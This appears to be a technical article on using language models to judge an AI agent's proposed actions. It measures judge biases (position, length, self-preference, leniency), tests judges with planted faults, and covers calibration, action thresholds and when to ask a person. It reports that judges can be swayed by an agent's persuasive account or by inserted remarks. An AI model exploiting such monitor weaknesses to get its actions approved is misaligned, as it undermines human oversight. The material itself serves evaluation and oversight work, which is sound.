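|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 8.3 |
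| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.5 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 19.2 |

Norman and colleagues switched off built-in reasoning in several models, including GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2, so those models might do better in normal use. Qwen 3 8B had the strongest position bias but also agreed with itself most across repeated runs (0.992), so repeating a call can't reveal this bias.

The size of the bias also depends on the material. Haiku 4.5 was fairly neutral on MT-Bench, but *BayesJudge* (2026) reports that the model strongly favored the second position when comparing summaries. Among the 908 pairs on which its answer depended on the order, it chose whichever summary came second in both orders for 794 pairs, and whichever came first for only one.

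Position bias is strongest when the candidates are close in quality, according to the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), and an agent's candidate actions often are close in quality. If the agent also lists them in order of preference, a judge that favors the first position will tend to pick the agent's first choice, and this agreement will look like independent support. Shuffling the candidates is easy and turns this bias into random error.

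### A swap test with counts

Suppose a designer takes 200 pairs of predicted outcomes from the shopping agent's records. The judge compares each pair twice, once in each order, and must pick a winner.

| Result over the two orders | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Same action both times | 140 |
| First-listed action both times | 48 |
| Second-listed action both times | 12 |

The verdict flipped in 60 of 200 pairs, or 30%. The judge chose the first-listed action both times in 48 of those pairs and the second-listed action both times in 12, a difference of 36. If the judge had no position preference, the 60 pairs would split about evenly, and the difference would have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{60} \approx 7.7$. A difference of 36 is more than four standard deviations, so the judge favors the first position. Over all 400 calls, it chose the first-listed action 236 times, or 59%.

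Some flips may be ordinary variation between runs, so the designer also repeats the 200 comparisons in the same order. If only 16 verdicts change, order explains most of the 60 flips. Chance alone can account for reversals in at most 50% of pairs, because a judge that picks one action with probability $p$ regardless of order disagrees with itself in a fraction $2p(1-p)$ of them. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) found reversals in 55.4% of pairs across judges from four open-weight families, and in 78.8% for Gemma 2.

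Judging both orders and tossing a coin when they disagree is, on average, as accurate as judging once in a random order. Suppose the judge is right on 112 of the 140 stable pairs. On each of the other 60, exactly one order gives the right answer, so either method is right on about 30 of them, and its accuracy is $(112 + 30)/200 = 71\%$. The second call helps by identifying the 60 pairs that position decided, which the program can then settle in another way, such as choosing the action that is easier to undo.

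Awuni and colleagues point out that treating every flipped pair as a tie also discards information, because the judge may have had a real preference that its position bias outweighed. If token probabilities are available, averaging them over the two orders keeps some of that information. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) uses this method.

If the judge may answer "equal", counting only complete reversals can understate the effect of order. Suppose that in 25 of the 60 flipped pairs the judge now answers "equal" in one order and picks a winner in the other. The rate of complete reversals falls from 30% to 17.5%, although order still affects all 60 pairs. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* therefore counts reversals and one-sided ties separately.

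Comparing each pair in both orders doubles the number of calls. With five candidates, comparing every pair this way takes 20 calls, while scoring each candidate once takes five. Scoring candidates separately prevents their order from affecting the scores, but the prompt still lists the rubric's levels in some order, and *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) reports position bias in rubric-based scoring too. A designer can check for this bias without extra calls by reversing the list of levels in half of the runs.

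### Longer descriptions

A world model may describe sorting a list in 30 words and an order confirmation in 200. The longer description has more details that seem to match the request, so a judge may score it higher even if the extra words add no useful information.

Recent judges show little sign of favoring longer answers in ordinary comparisons. Norman and colleagues found that the correlation between the difference in length of two answers and the judge's verdict was below 0.011 for all 21 judges, though they used only one rubric. But the answers came from MT-Bench and differ in quality as well as length, so this result does not rule out a bias toward padded answers.

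Testing for length bias requires changing only the length. *BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) appended repeated sentences to good answers and asked a small judge, Qwen2.5-7B, to choose between the original and the padded copy. Out of 40 judgments per language, the judge chose the padded copy 3 times in English, 7 times each in Arabic and Swahili, and 10 times in Hindi. Each set of 40 came from only ten answers, so the differences between languages are uncertain.

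A judge could also pass this test because it favors short text. *Judging the Judges* (2026) therefore uses truncated answers as well as expanded ones. A judge that responds to quality rejects padding but still prefers a complete answer to one with its end cut off.

To test for length bias in the scoring of predicted outcomes, the designer can lengthen each saved prediction by restating what it already says, then score it again. Unlike the placebo notes described earlier, this keeps the prediction's content. Suppose padding raises the average score of 100 predictions by 0.06, with a standard error of 0.02. This increase is larger than the 0.05 by which "sort by price" beat "put top drive in basket" in the earlier example, so length alone could reverse such a choice.

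The simplest remedy is to have the world model fill in the same short fields for every action. This makes the calls cheaper, but a strict word limit may cut the most important fact, such as a charge to the saved card.

### Text from the judge's own family

One explanation for self-preference is familiarity. Awuni and colleagues found that judges gave each token in text from their own model family about twice the probability they gave tokens in other text. Controlling for this difference reduced the estimated family preference by 61%, which suggests but does not prove that familiarity causes the preference.

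Measuring self-preference is difficult because a strong model may prefer its own answers for good reason. Awuni and colleagues illustrate the problem with the share of support that judges gave to answers from two families:

| Answers from | Same-family judge | Average of the other three judges | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 points |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 points |

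Comparing different judges on the same answers separates a judge's bias toward its own model family from differences in answer quality. This comparison shows the same bias in the Qwen and Yi judges, and a range of 3.4 to 8.4 points across the four families. Looking at each judge alone makes Qwen seem very biased and Yi seem fair, because the Qwen judge supports Qwen's answers 16 points more than other families' answers, while the Yi judge shows no such preference for Yi's. However, the other judges also supported Qwen's answers more, so the 16-point gap partly reflects quality.

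Studies of agents have also found that some judges favor models from their own family. In *GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026), judges scored customer-service agents on a seven-point scale. Claude Opus 4.8's score minus GPT-5.5's was 0.75 points higher for Claude agents than for others. Even so, the ranking by Opus 4.8 had a correlation of 0.94 with the agents' actual success. In *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026), all four judges favored their own family most. The effect was strongest for Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3-32B and much weaker for GPT-5. *K-Bench* (2026), which evaluates scientific agents, reports almost no self-preference for Grok 4.5. However, GPT-5.6 Sol ranked Luna, a smaller model from its own family, second of nine models, while the two other judges ranked it fourth.

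Other studies find the bias small or inconsistent. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 judges on answers of nearly equal quality. Eight favored their own answers and nine disfavored them, according to *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026). Żatuchin also reanalyzed an experiment in which five older models chose between human-written and model-written descriptions of products, papers and films. All five favored model-written text, but their extra preference for their own was only 1.9 percentage points, which could be due to chance. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* found that only about half of earlier examples of self-preference remained significant after accounting for the judges' general uncertainty.

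Telling the judge who produced something can create a bias. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, score selections of story elements one at a time. Without labels, self-preference disappeared once they controlled for quality and for how strict each judge was. When the prompt called a selection "your own", scores were about 0.4 points higher on a seven-point scale than when it credited another model, whether or not the label was true. The judge's prompt should therefore not mention who proposed an action.

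Self-preference matters little in the choice between "sort by price" and "Buy now" if the same model wrote both predictions, because it raises both scores together. It matters more when the predictions come from different models, when a judge compares agents, or when an action must reach a minimum score.

To test for self-preference, the designer scores the same predictions with judges from two model families and checks whether each judge favors its own family's predictions more than the other judge does. This requires a second set of calls and a separate threshold for each judge, because judges differ in strictness. In the study by Bodhwani and colleagues, GPT-5.5 graded about 0.8 points lower than Opus 4.8. Yang, Hu and colleagues had the judge compare answers on one dimension at a time, which reduced self-preference by 31.5% on average. This method requires only a longer prompt and reply.

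Even when only one model writes predictions, a judge may approve a mistake it would make itself as an agent, such as wrongly clicking "Buy now". *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) found that judges were especially likely to favor their own wrong answers on tasks they could not do well.

### Too many passes

Most judges of computer-use agents err toward reporting success. This may be because a failure often consists of something missing, such as a price comparison the agent never made, while the signs of success are visible on the page. In the tests by Sun and colleagues, wrong passes outnumbered wrong rejections three to one across all judges and about two to one among the strongest. An agent's persuasive account of its work can contribute to this leniency, but it is not the only cause. *Let's Think in Two Steps* (2025) found the same leniency when the judges saw none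 of the agent's own text, and also when judge and agent came from different model families.

Not all judges are lenient, though. Claude Opus 5.5 missed almost half of the successes in the web-agent test described in the previous section. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) also found that many judges are easier to push toward a verdict of failure than toward one of success. The study added a remark that contradicted the judge's verdict. On search tasks, remarks that the agent had failed overturned 53% of correct verdicts, while remarks that it had succeeded overturned 14%. Claims of failure were more effective on four of the five datasets.

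The more candidates a lenient judge scores, the more likely it is that a bad one passes. If all five candidates are bad and the judge independently passes each one 10% of the time, the chance that at least one passes is $1 - 0.9^5 \approx 41\%$.

Improving the agent can make the judge less useful. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a survey of AI in physical tasks, describes a robot that sometimes left an object hovering instead of placing it in a tray. The same judge accepted 31.1% of these failures at first and 50.0% after the robot had improved. In more of the remaining failures, the object hovered below the tray's rim, and the judge accepted 148 of 160 failures of this kind.

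Stricter instructions are easy to add, but the survey notes that they make the judge reject more good actions along with the bad ones. The agent then makes more calls to propose alternatives. Before changing the prompt, a designer needs to know which faults the judge misses, and can test this by planting known faults in proposed actions and checking whether the judge accepts them.

### Damaging a correct trajectory

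BabelJudge, which KC released in June 2026, creates test cases without human labels. It takes a good text or trajectory, damages it in a known way and checks whether the judge still prefers the original. It shows each pair in both orders, so every test also measures position bias. For trajectories, KC defines nine kinds of damage:

| Damage | Example from the shopping task |
|---|---|
| Change an argument value | A price limit of $60 becomes $67 |
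| Swap one tool for another from the same trajectory | The agent calls "search" where it should call "sort" |
| Insert a call to an undefined tool | The agent calls "find_best_deal", which does not exist |
| Remove a required argument | The agent adds a product to the basket without its number |
| Add a meaningless argument | The search includes a nonsense setting |
| Drop a middle step | The price comparison disappears |
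| Change a tool's result | The shop returns a different price |
| Stop halfway | The trajectory ends at the list of drives |
| Repeat steps | The agent opens the same page several times |

Repeating steps tests whether a judge prefers longer trajectories, and inserting a call to an undefined tool tests whether it notices that the tool does not exist. Changing an argument's value or removing an argument tests whether it notices wrong arguments. The judge can see the tool calls alone or together with the agent's thoughts.

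KC reports no results for any of these trajectory tests. BabelJudge's published measurements cover only texts and one judge, Qwen2.5-7B, with 200 calls per language:

| Language | Chose the original | Same verdict in both orders | Chose the padded copy | Reliability score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 81.5% | 63% | 7.5% | 0.700 |
| Hindi | 83.5% | 67% | 25.0% | 0.714 |
| Arabic | 77.0% | 64% | 17.5% | 0.695 |
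| Swahili | 66.0% | 48% | 17.5% | 0.550 |

The reliability score combines accuracy $a$, order consistency $c$, position bias $\Delta$ (the difference in accuracy between the two orders) and the share of padded copies chosen $v$:

$$R = (0.6a + 0.4c)(1 - 0.8|\Delta|)\bigl(1 - 0.7\max(0, 2v-1)\bigr).$$

The last factor lowers the score only if the judge prefers padded copies more than half the time, so Hindi has the highest reliability score despite the worst result on padding. KC chose the weights and suggests a minimum score of 0.65, but the separate measurements are more useful than the total.

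The support-desk test by Mohammadi included some similar faults. The 14-billion-parameter judge could see every step, but when prompted to assess only the final reply, it flagged 32 of 50 runs in which the agent looked up an invented product number and only 6 of 50 in which the agent called the wrong tool. When prompted to check each step, it caught all 100. It also flagged four runs by a real agent that a rule-based checker had passed, and the agent had repeated a call in each. These runs show no sign that the judge prefers longer trajectories, but four is a very small sample. Mohammadi did not test calls to undefined tools, which a program can catch with less computation by comparing each call with the list of available tools.

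Telling the judge to check each step did not help with every fault. Some runs ended with an invented promise to the customer, in one of four wordings. The judge caught one wording all 8 times it appeared, but the other three in only 1 of 42 runs. An 8-billion-parameter judge flagged 99% of faulty runs, but it also flagged every clean one. A test with planted faults therefore also needs the original runs, to measure how often the judge flags clean runs.

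To test a judge of proposed actions, the designer can plant a fault in the predicted outcome, for example by changing a drive's capacity. Suppose the judge rejects 70 of 100 damaged predictions and 20 of the 100 originals. The difference of 50 percentage points measures how well it detects the fault, and the 30 damaged predictions that still pass show where it is too lenient. The test takes 200 calls, and the designer has to check that each change makes the outcome worse. Dropping a middle step, for instance, does no harm if the step was unnecessary.

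A tester can also plant a fault by changing the request and keeping the outcome the same. For example, a judge should pass an order confirmation for the cheapest drive when the user asked for the cheapest, but fail it when the user asked for the fastest. *AgentHorizon* (2026) pairs trajectories with instructions they fulfill and with similar ones they narrowly fail. Qwen 3.6 27B called 98.9% of both the matching and mismatched cases successful when it saw no instruction, so a judge that only recognizes a completed workflow can't tell them apart.

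Success on planted faults may not carry over to natural ones. Mohammadi's judge caught 44 of 50 planted early stops. When a language model ran the support desk, the rule-based checker flagged 13 runs, all early stops, and the judge caught only 6 of them.

### Why a panel helps less than its size suggests

If one judge has a bias, averaging several different judges might cancel it. This works for biases that point in different directions, such as each judge's preference for its own family. It does not work if the judges make the same mistakes. For $n$ judges whose errors have an average correlation of $\rho$, the panel is worth about

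$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent judges. As the panel grows, this number approaches $1/\rho$. With a correlation of 0.4, even a thousand judges are worth only about 2.5.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine judges from seven model families on classifying the logical relation between pairs of sentences. The correlation among the judges was 0.39, which makes them equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. On one dataset, the majority vote was right 72.0% of the time and the best single judge 71.8%. On another, the majority vote was right 77.7% of the time, well below the best judge's 84.2%.

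Newer models are more accurate, but their errors overlap even more. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, compared panels on 400 pairs of answers:

| Panel | Judges | Error correlation | Worth in independent judges | Majority accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small open-weight models | 5 | 0.20 | 2.77 | 70.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.41 | 93.3% |
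| Six frontier and five open-weight models | 11 | 0.19 | 3.83 | 91.5% |

The mixed panel contained the most independent information, but its majority vote was less accurate than the three frontier models' vote because its weaker judges had equal votes. On a second dataset, where the frontier models had less of an advantage, the mixed panel was the most accurate.

A panel of judges may do no better than a single judge on close choices, where an agent most needs help. Bodhwani and colleagues examined 87 pairs of customer-service agents with similar success rates. Their best judge favored the worse agent in 27 pairs (31%), and so did the average of four judges. Declining to rank pairs whose scores differed by no more than the expected noise reduced the error rate to 14.8% on the remaining pairs.

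Each additional judge requires another call per candidate, so before adding one, a designer should check how often it makes the same errors as the current judge on a small set of decisions with known answers. A panel that repeats the same model is usually the weakest kind. Mohammadi's three-vote majority tripled the cost without a measurable gain. It missed an invented promise in 42 cases, and in 32 of those, none of the three votes had caught the promise.

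## Checking calibration and setting a threshold for action

An agent needs only a correct ranking to pick the best of several actions, but it needs a probability of success to decide whether to act at all. If all the scores are too high, bad purchases can pass a fixed threshold.

Ranking accuracy cannot reveal such an error. Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* that any conversion of the scores that strictly preserves their order also preserves how well they rank.

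### Two measures of calibration

Scores are calibrated if, among all actions with a score of $p$, a share $p$ succeeds. The designer has to define success first. For "Buy now", success could mean that the user wanted this order, and for "sort by price", it could mean that the agent goes on to complete the task.

The expected calibration error sorts $N$ actions into groups by score. In each group $k$ it compares the average score $\bar s_k$ with the share of successes $\bar y_k$, then averages the gaps, weighted by the number of actions $n_k$:

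$$\text{ECE} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}\,|\bar y_k - \bar s_k|.$$

The Brier score needs no groups. It is the average squared difference between each score $s_i$ and the result $y_i$, which is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (s_i - y_i)^2.$$

Lower is better for both the Brier score and the calibration error. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, a survey by Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), explains that calibration alone is not enough, because a judge that gives every action the overall success rate is perfectly calibrated but doesn't distinguish better actions from worse ones. The Brier score rewards making that distinction. The calibration error also depends on how scores are grouped. Three levels form natural groups, but averages of 20 judgments have to be divided into ranges, and the choice of ranges can change which of two judges looks better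 calibrated.

### An example with 200 actions

Suppose the shopping agent's judge has labeled 200 actions once each, and the designer knows how each one turned out.

| Level | Actions | Succeeded | Success rate | Level value | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 60 | 42 | 0.70 | 1 | 0.30 |
| On track | 90 | 27 | 0.30 | 0.5 | 0.20 |
| Failure | 50 | 5 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |

The calibration error is

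$$\frac{60 \cdot 0.30 + 90 \cdot 0.20 + 50 \cdot 0.10}{200} = 0.205.$$

For the Brier score, each of the 18 failures labeled "success" and the 5 successes labeled "failure" adds 1 to the total, and each of the 90 "on track" actions adds 0.25 whatever its result. The total is 45.5, and dividing by 200 gives 0.2275. Of the 200 actions, 74 succeeded, or 37%. Always predicting 0.37 would give a Brier score of $0.37 \cdot 0.63 = 0.233$, so the judge's scores are only slightly better than a constant prediction.

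Yet the judge clearly can tell actions apart, since those it labels "success" succeed seven times as often as those it labels "failure". A standard decomposition of the Brier score, which Lin and colleagues trace to Murphy (1973), shows where the advantage goes:

$$\underbrace{0.2275}_{\text{Brier}} = \underbrace{0.0475}_{\text{miscalibration}} - \underbrace{0.0531}_{\text{separation}} + \underbrace{0.2331}_{\text{base rate}}.$$

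The first term is the average squared gap in the table. The second term measures how far the three success rates lie from 37%. Separating good actions from bad ones improves the judge's score by 0.0531, but the errors in the values 1, 0.5 and 0 cancel almost all of that improvement.

Assigning each level its measured success rate (0.70, 0.30 and 0.10) removes the miscalibration term and lowers the Brier score to 0.18, without any change to the judge or its prompt.

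The new values can also change which action wins when the program averages several judgments. In the earlier example with 20 judgments each, "sort by price" now scores 0.28 and loses to "put top drive in basket", which scores 0.30. Afrin and Shihab's result does not rule this out, because the program converts the levels before averaging them rather than converting the finished scores.

Averages need their own calibration. With these values, no average can exceed 0.70, even if the judge labels an action "success" 20 times out of 20. Such actions may well succeed more often than actions that are judged only once and labeled "success". If the agent uses averages, the designer should measure success rates for ranges of the average.

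### How far to trust the measured rates

The calibration error is zero on the 200 actions that supplied the new values, because the designer set each value equal to the observed rate, so testing the values requires new actions. Even if nothing has changed, a second sample of the same size and mix would have a calibration error of about 0.06 because of chance differences between the two samples.

The rate of 0.70 comes from 60 actions. Its standard error is $\sqrt{0.7 \cdot 0.3/60} \approx 0.059$, which gives a 95% interval of about 0.58 to 0.82. Narrowing the interval to between 0.65 and 0.75 would take about 320 "success" labels. If the mix of levels stayed the same, the designer would have to check more than 1,000 actions to collect that many.

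A rate that is right on average can be wrong for the actions that matter most. Suppose 20 of the 60 "success" labels were for purchases, and 10 of those were right, while the other 40 were for other actions, and 32 of those were right. The overall rate is still 42 out of 60, or 70%, but a "success" label has a 50% chance of being right for a purchase and an 80% chance for other actions. Purchases should therefore have their own sample, so that their rate can be estimated separately.

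A designer also can't multiply calibrated scores for single steps to get the chance that the whole task succeeds. Lin and colleagues give a counterexample with two steps that each succeed half the time, so the product is 0.25. If both steps depend on the same fact, such as whether the drive is in stock, they succeed or fail together and the true chance is 0.5. If each step succeeds only when the other fails, the true chance is 0.

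The measured rates can also stop holding when the tasks or the models change. Afrin and Shihab tested this with 13 judge models that rated the correctness of answers in eight areas, including mathematics, summaries and program code. They fitted a conversion from scores to probabilities in one area and applied it in another, 1,176 times in all. One method, Platt scaling, fits two numbers, $a$ and $b$:

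$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a \cdot \text{logit}(s) + b)}}, \qquad \text{logit}(s) = \log\frac{s}{1-s}.$$

Temperature scaling fits only one parameter, which makes all scores more or less extreme. In the 448 main transfers, Platt scaling fitted on the old area gave a worse Brier score than leaving the scores alone in 34% of cases, compared with 13% for temperature scaling. Temperature scaling fitted on 16 labeled answers from the new area did worse than no scaling in 9%. Most of the judges were small, but the one frontier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, showed a similar pattern. Transferred Platt scaling worsened its Brier score by 0.052, while Platt scaling with 16 new labels improved it by 0.052.

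Calibrating the judge in a new area requires some new labels, because no method can guarantee calibration from unlabeled data without further assumptions. Afrin and Shihab prove this with a case in which the judge gives every answer in the new area the same score. The scores would be identical whether a quarter or three quarters of the answers were correct, so any single value the score is converted to would be off by at least 0.25 in one of the two cases.

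*Quantiles, Not Points* (2026) uses a small labeled set to adjust a judge's ratings to match human ratings, again without retraining the judge. An adjusted rating of 4 out of 5 is still not a probability of success, so setting a threshold for action also requires recorded results.

### A threshold from gains and losses

Suppose an action brings a gain $g$ if it succeeds and a loss $l$ if it fails, both compared with doing nothing. If it succeeds with probability $p$, its expected value is $pg - (1-p)l$. The agent should act if this is positive:

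$$pg > (1-p)l \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p > \frac{l}{g+l}.$$

The threshold depends only on the ratio of loss to gain. If a correct purchase saves the user $10 worth of time and a wrong one costs $30 in shipping and effort, the threshold is $30/(10+30) = 0.75$.

| Loss compared with gain | Threshold | Levels that reach it |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 0.09 | All three |
| Equal | 0.50 | Success |
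| Three times | 0.75 | None |
| Ten times | 0.91 | None |

When the loss is three times the gain, even a "success" label does not justify a purchase, because the expected value is $0.70 \cdot \$10 - 0.30 \cdot \$30 = -\$2$ per purchase. If the agent used the original value of 1, all 60 purchases would clear any threshold, and it would make them all, gaining $420 and losing $540. The same agent can still click "sort by price" when the judge labels that click only "on track", as the first row shows. A useless sort wastes a few seconds, so a 30% chance of success is enough.

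The interval from 0.58 to 0.82 includes 0.75, so 60 results are too few to show whether "success" falls short of it. Someone cautious can require the lower end of the interval to exceed the threshold. The agent then needs more evidence before it may act alone.

The agent may also have a better alternative than doing nothing. If it can compare prices first and buy later, waiting has an expected value $w$ above zero, and the threshold becomes $(l+w)/(g+l)$. With $w = \$2$, the threshold rises from 0.75 to 0.80.

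Better calibration does not always improve decisions at a fixed threshold. Afrin and Shihab tested a rule that accepted an answer if its score was at least 0.5. Platt scaling fitted on the other areas lowered many scores to below 0.5, so the share of answers accepted fell from 74% to 37%, and the average loss per decision rose from 0.507 to 0.728. The designer should therefore also add up the gains and losses that the rule would have produced on the test data.

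### Why the highest score is too high

An agent usually applies the threshold to the candidate action with the highest score, and random error tends to have raised that score. Statisticians call this the optimizer's curse. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) credits the idea to Harrison and March (1984) and Smith and Winkler (2006).

For $N$ equally good actions whose scores have independent, normally distributed errors with standard deviation $\sigma$, *Decision System Engineering* (2026) gives the average excess of the highest score as

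$$\sigma \cdot m_N,$$

where $m_N$ is the expected maximum of $N$ draws from a standard normal distribution. For five actions $m_5 \approx 1.16$. With a standard error of 0.067, which "sort by price" had after 20 judgments in the earlier example, the winner's score is about 0.08 too high. With ten actions the excess is 0.10, and with twenty it is 0.13.

Choosing the highest-scoring of several proposed actions can let through an action that should fail the threshold. Suppose five possible purchases each have a true success rate of 0.70, and their calibrated scores have a standard error of 0.067. None should pass a threshold of 0.75. A single purchase passes by chance about 23% of the time, but the highest-scoring of the five passes about 73% of the time, and its score averages 0.78.

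The excess shrinks if the actions differ in quality, because the action with the highest score is then often better than the others. *Decision System Engineering* replaces $\sigma$ with $\sigma\sqrt{1-\lambda}$, where $\lambda$ is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences. If the true success rates have a standard deviation of 0.20, $\lambda$ is about 0.90 and the excess for five actions falls to 0.025.

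A threshold inflates the scores of the actions an agent takes, even when there is only one candidate, because the agent acts only on candidates that pass. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* works out a case in which the candidate's true value is one standard error below the threshold. When such a candidate passes, its score is on average 1.53 standard errors too high, which would be 0.10 here.

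One remedy is to judge the winner 20 more times and compare only the new average with the threshold. This removes the favorable random errors from the first round, but not errors that recur in every judgment, such as overlooking the word "cheapest", which also inflate the winner's score. The other remedy is to measure success rates on actions that the agent selected in the same way, from the same number of candidates, so that the rates include the effect of picking the highest score.

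### Agents that predict their own failure

An agent could also estimate its own chance of success. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports that some agents that succeeded 22% of the time predicted a 77% success rate. Estimates made before the work began tended to separate successes from failures better than reviews made afterwards, even though the agents had less information at that point. These differences were not always significant. Asking the model to look for bugs gave the best calibration.

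*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) trained agents to estimate their chance of success more accurately. At each step, a small Qwen2.5 model wrote an action and a confidence from 0 to 100. The confidence was meant to be the probability that the whole attempt would succeed given the history so far, not that the current step was correct. The agent made six attempts at each training task, and the final result of an attempt was the label $y$ for every step in it. The main part of the reward for a confidence $c$ was $1-(c-y)^2$, which is highest on average when $c$ equals the true probability.

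Such a confidence can look informative because the task is easy, because the episode is near its end, or because this particular attempt is going well. Hathidara separated these reasons by comparing steps from different tasks, from different attempts at the same task, and from the same point in those attempts. This was necessary because failed attempts run longer, so a baseline that used only the step number predicted success over all steps at least as well as any of the trained agents. Lin and colleagues report a similar problem with four models on tasks of up to 50 steps, where stated confidence did not consistently beat the step number.

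In ALFWorld, the text-based household environment, training with four versions of the reward gave these results:

| Measure | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration error, all steps | 0.419 | 0.053–0.115 |
| Brier score, all steps | 0.250 | 0.044–0.054 |
| Success rate of the 10% most confident early steps | 49% | 56–66% |
| Ranking of attempts at the same task, early steps (0.5 is chance) | 0.606 | 0.585–0.661 |

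The scores in the first two rows are less impressive than they look, because only 5.7% of all steps belonged to successful attempts. Always predicting 5.7% would give a Brier score of 0.054. As Hathidara points out, the agents had largely learned to predict a low chance of success.

The third row is better evidence of a useful signal. The program considers only the first three steps of each attempt and acts on the most confident tenth, which Hathidara calls selective execution. The success rate rose by clearly more than chance would explain for three of the four rewards, while a control agent trained only on the answer format showed no gain. The overall success rate was about 20%, so the most confident attempts are much more likely to succeed. Still, a 66% success rate is too low for a purchase that requires 75%.

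According to the last row, training did not help the agent tell a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. Instead, the agent learned to recognize hard tasks from the first step, before the environment had responded. In a second environment, TextWorld, training did improve the ranking of attempts at the same task, but only in the early steps. An agent trained this way could tell a user at the start that it will probably fail. Its confidence is less suited to choosing between "sort by price" and "Buy now", since all the candidate actions belong to the same task.

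### Confidence from the first token

*MLE-World* takes its confidence from a much narrower prediction. Before the world model describes how a machine-learning program will run, it writes one token for the type of error, with a special token for "no error". *MLE-World* uses the highest probability among the 82 possible tokens as the confidence. On 1,700 new programs, the predicted error type was right 86% of the time. When *MLE-World* sorted these programs into five groups by confidence, the accuracy of every part of the prediction rose with each step up in confidence.

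The agent then runs a program for real only if the confidence is below a threshold. The threshold depends on the predicted outcome, because outcomes differ in how much harm a mistake does and how long a check takes. For a predicted success the threshold is 0.50, since checking means a long training run. For a predicted crash it is higher, at 0.56 or 0.83 depending on the search method, since a crash usually takes seconds and produces an exact error message. The agent never runs a program that is predicted to time out, and it always runs one whose predicted score would be a new best.

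This saved 30–40% of the execution time across five search methods. Average results rose for four methods and fell for one. Only one of these changes, a gain, exceeded two standard errors. In a separate test, a gate that skipped runs at random needed more execution time for similar results, so the confidence is informative. The thresholds came from trial runs rather than from gains and losses, so the confidence had to rank predictions well but did not need to be calibrated.

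When the system is unsure, it runs the program, because that is a safe way to find out. A shopping agent that is unsure about "Buy now" has to refrain from clicking it. The results also come mainly from tasks that the world model saw in training. On three new tasks, the model's predicted output matched the real output 53% of the time, compared with 78% on familiar tasks.

### Whether models act on the confidence they state

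The January 2026 experiment by Wang, Zhou and colleagues suggests that telling a model the penalty for a mistake and letting it decide is not a good substitute for a threshold. A correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost $\lambda$ points and skipping earned 0, so the rule above gives a threshold of $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$, which rises from 9% to 99% as the penalty rises from 0.1 to 100. The models almost never skipped a question, and instructing them to base the decision on their confidence changed their behavior very little.

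A program that applied the threshold to the stated confidence did better, but the confidence was unreliable. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, the ten models had calibration errors between 0.47 and 0.85. With penalties of 10 or more, the program cut the average loss, scaled by the size of the penalty, from 0.688 to 0.004 for GPT-5-nano and from 0.517 to 0.169 for Gemini 3 Flash. All ten models still lost points on average, while skipping every question would have scored 0, so even the correct rule loses points if the probabilities are too high.

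*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) reached a more favorable conclusion. The researchers first measured GPT-4o's confidence on 1,000 multiple-choice questions, then asked the same questions with an extra option to abstain. The model abstained on 57% of them, mostly those where its confidence had been low. It was equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence was about 77%. In Gemma 3 27B, the researchers also altered the internal activity associated with confidence. The model abstained 66.5% of the time when they lowered it and 7.0% of the time when they raised it, so confidence was a cause of the behavior.

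Kumaran and colleagues urged the models to be careful or gave them a threshold in percent, while Wang and colleagues stated a penalty from which the model had to work out the threshold. A model can use its confidence and still fail to adjust to the penalty for a mistake. The behavior also depended on the prompt's wording. Gemma hardly responded to the first prompt with a stated threshold, and Kumaran's team tried 20 paraphrases before choosing one that worked. GPT-4o's 77% happens to be close to the 0.75 threshold in the shopping example, but nothing would raise it to 0.91 for a more expensive purchase. Computing the threshold outside the model avoids relying on the model to adjust it.

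### When to ask a person

An agent that may not act alone can ask the user. Suppose asking costs $c$ in time and attention, and the user always decides correctly. The agent then earns the gain whenever the action is right and never suffers the loss, so asking is worth $pg - c$. It beats doing nothing if $p > c/g$, and it beats acting alone if $(1-p)l > c$, which means $p < 1 - c/l$. With a gain of $10, a loss of $30 and a cost of $2 per question, the rule is:

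| Chance of success | Best choice | Level in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.20 | Do nothing | Failure (0.10) |
| 0.20 to 0.93 | Ask | On track (0.30), success (0.70) |
| Above 0.93 | Act | None |

When the judge labels a purchase a "success", asking the user first is worth $5, compared with −$2 for acting alone. Real users sometimes approve wrong purchases, especially if the agent asks often, which lowers the value of asking.

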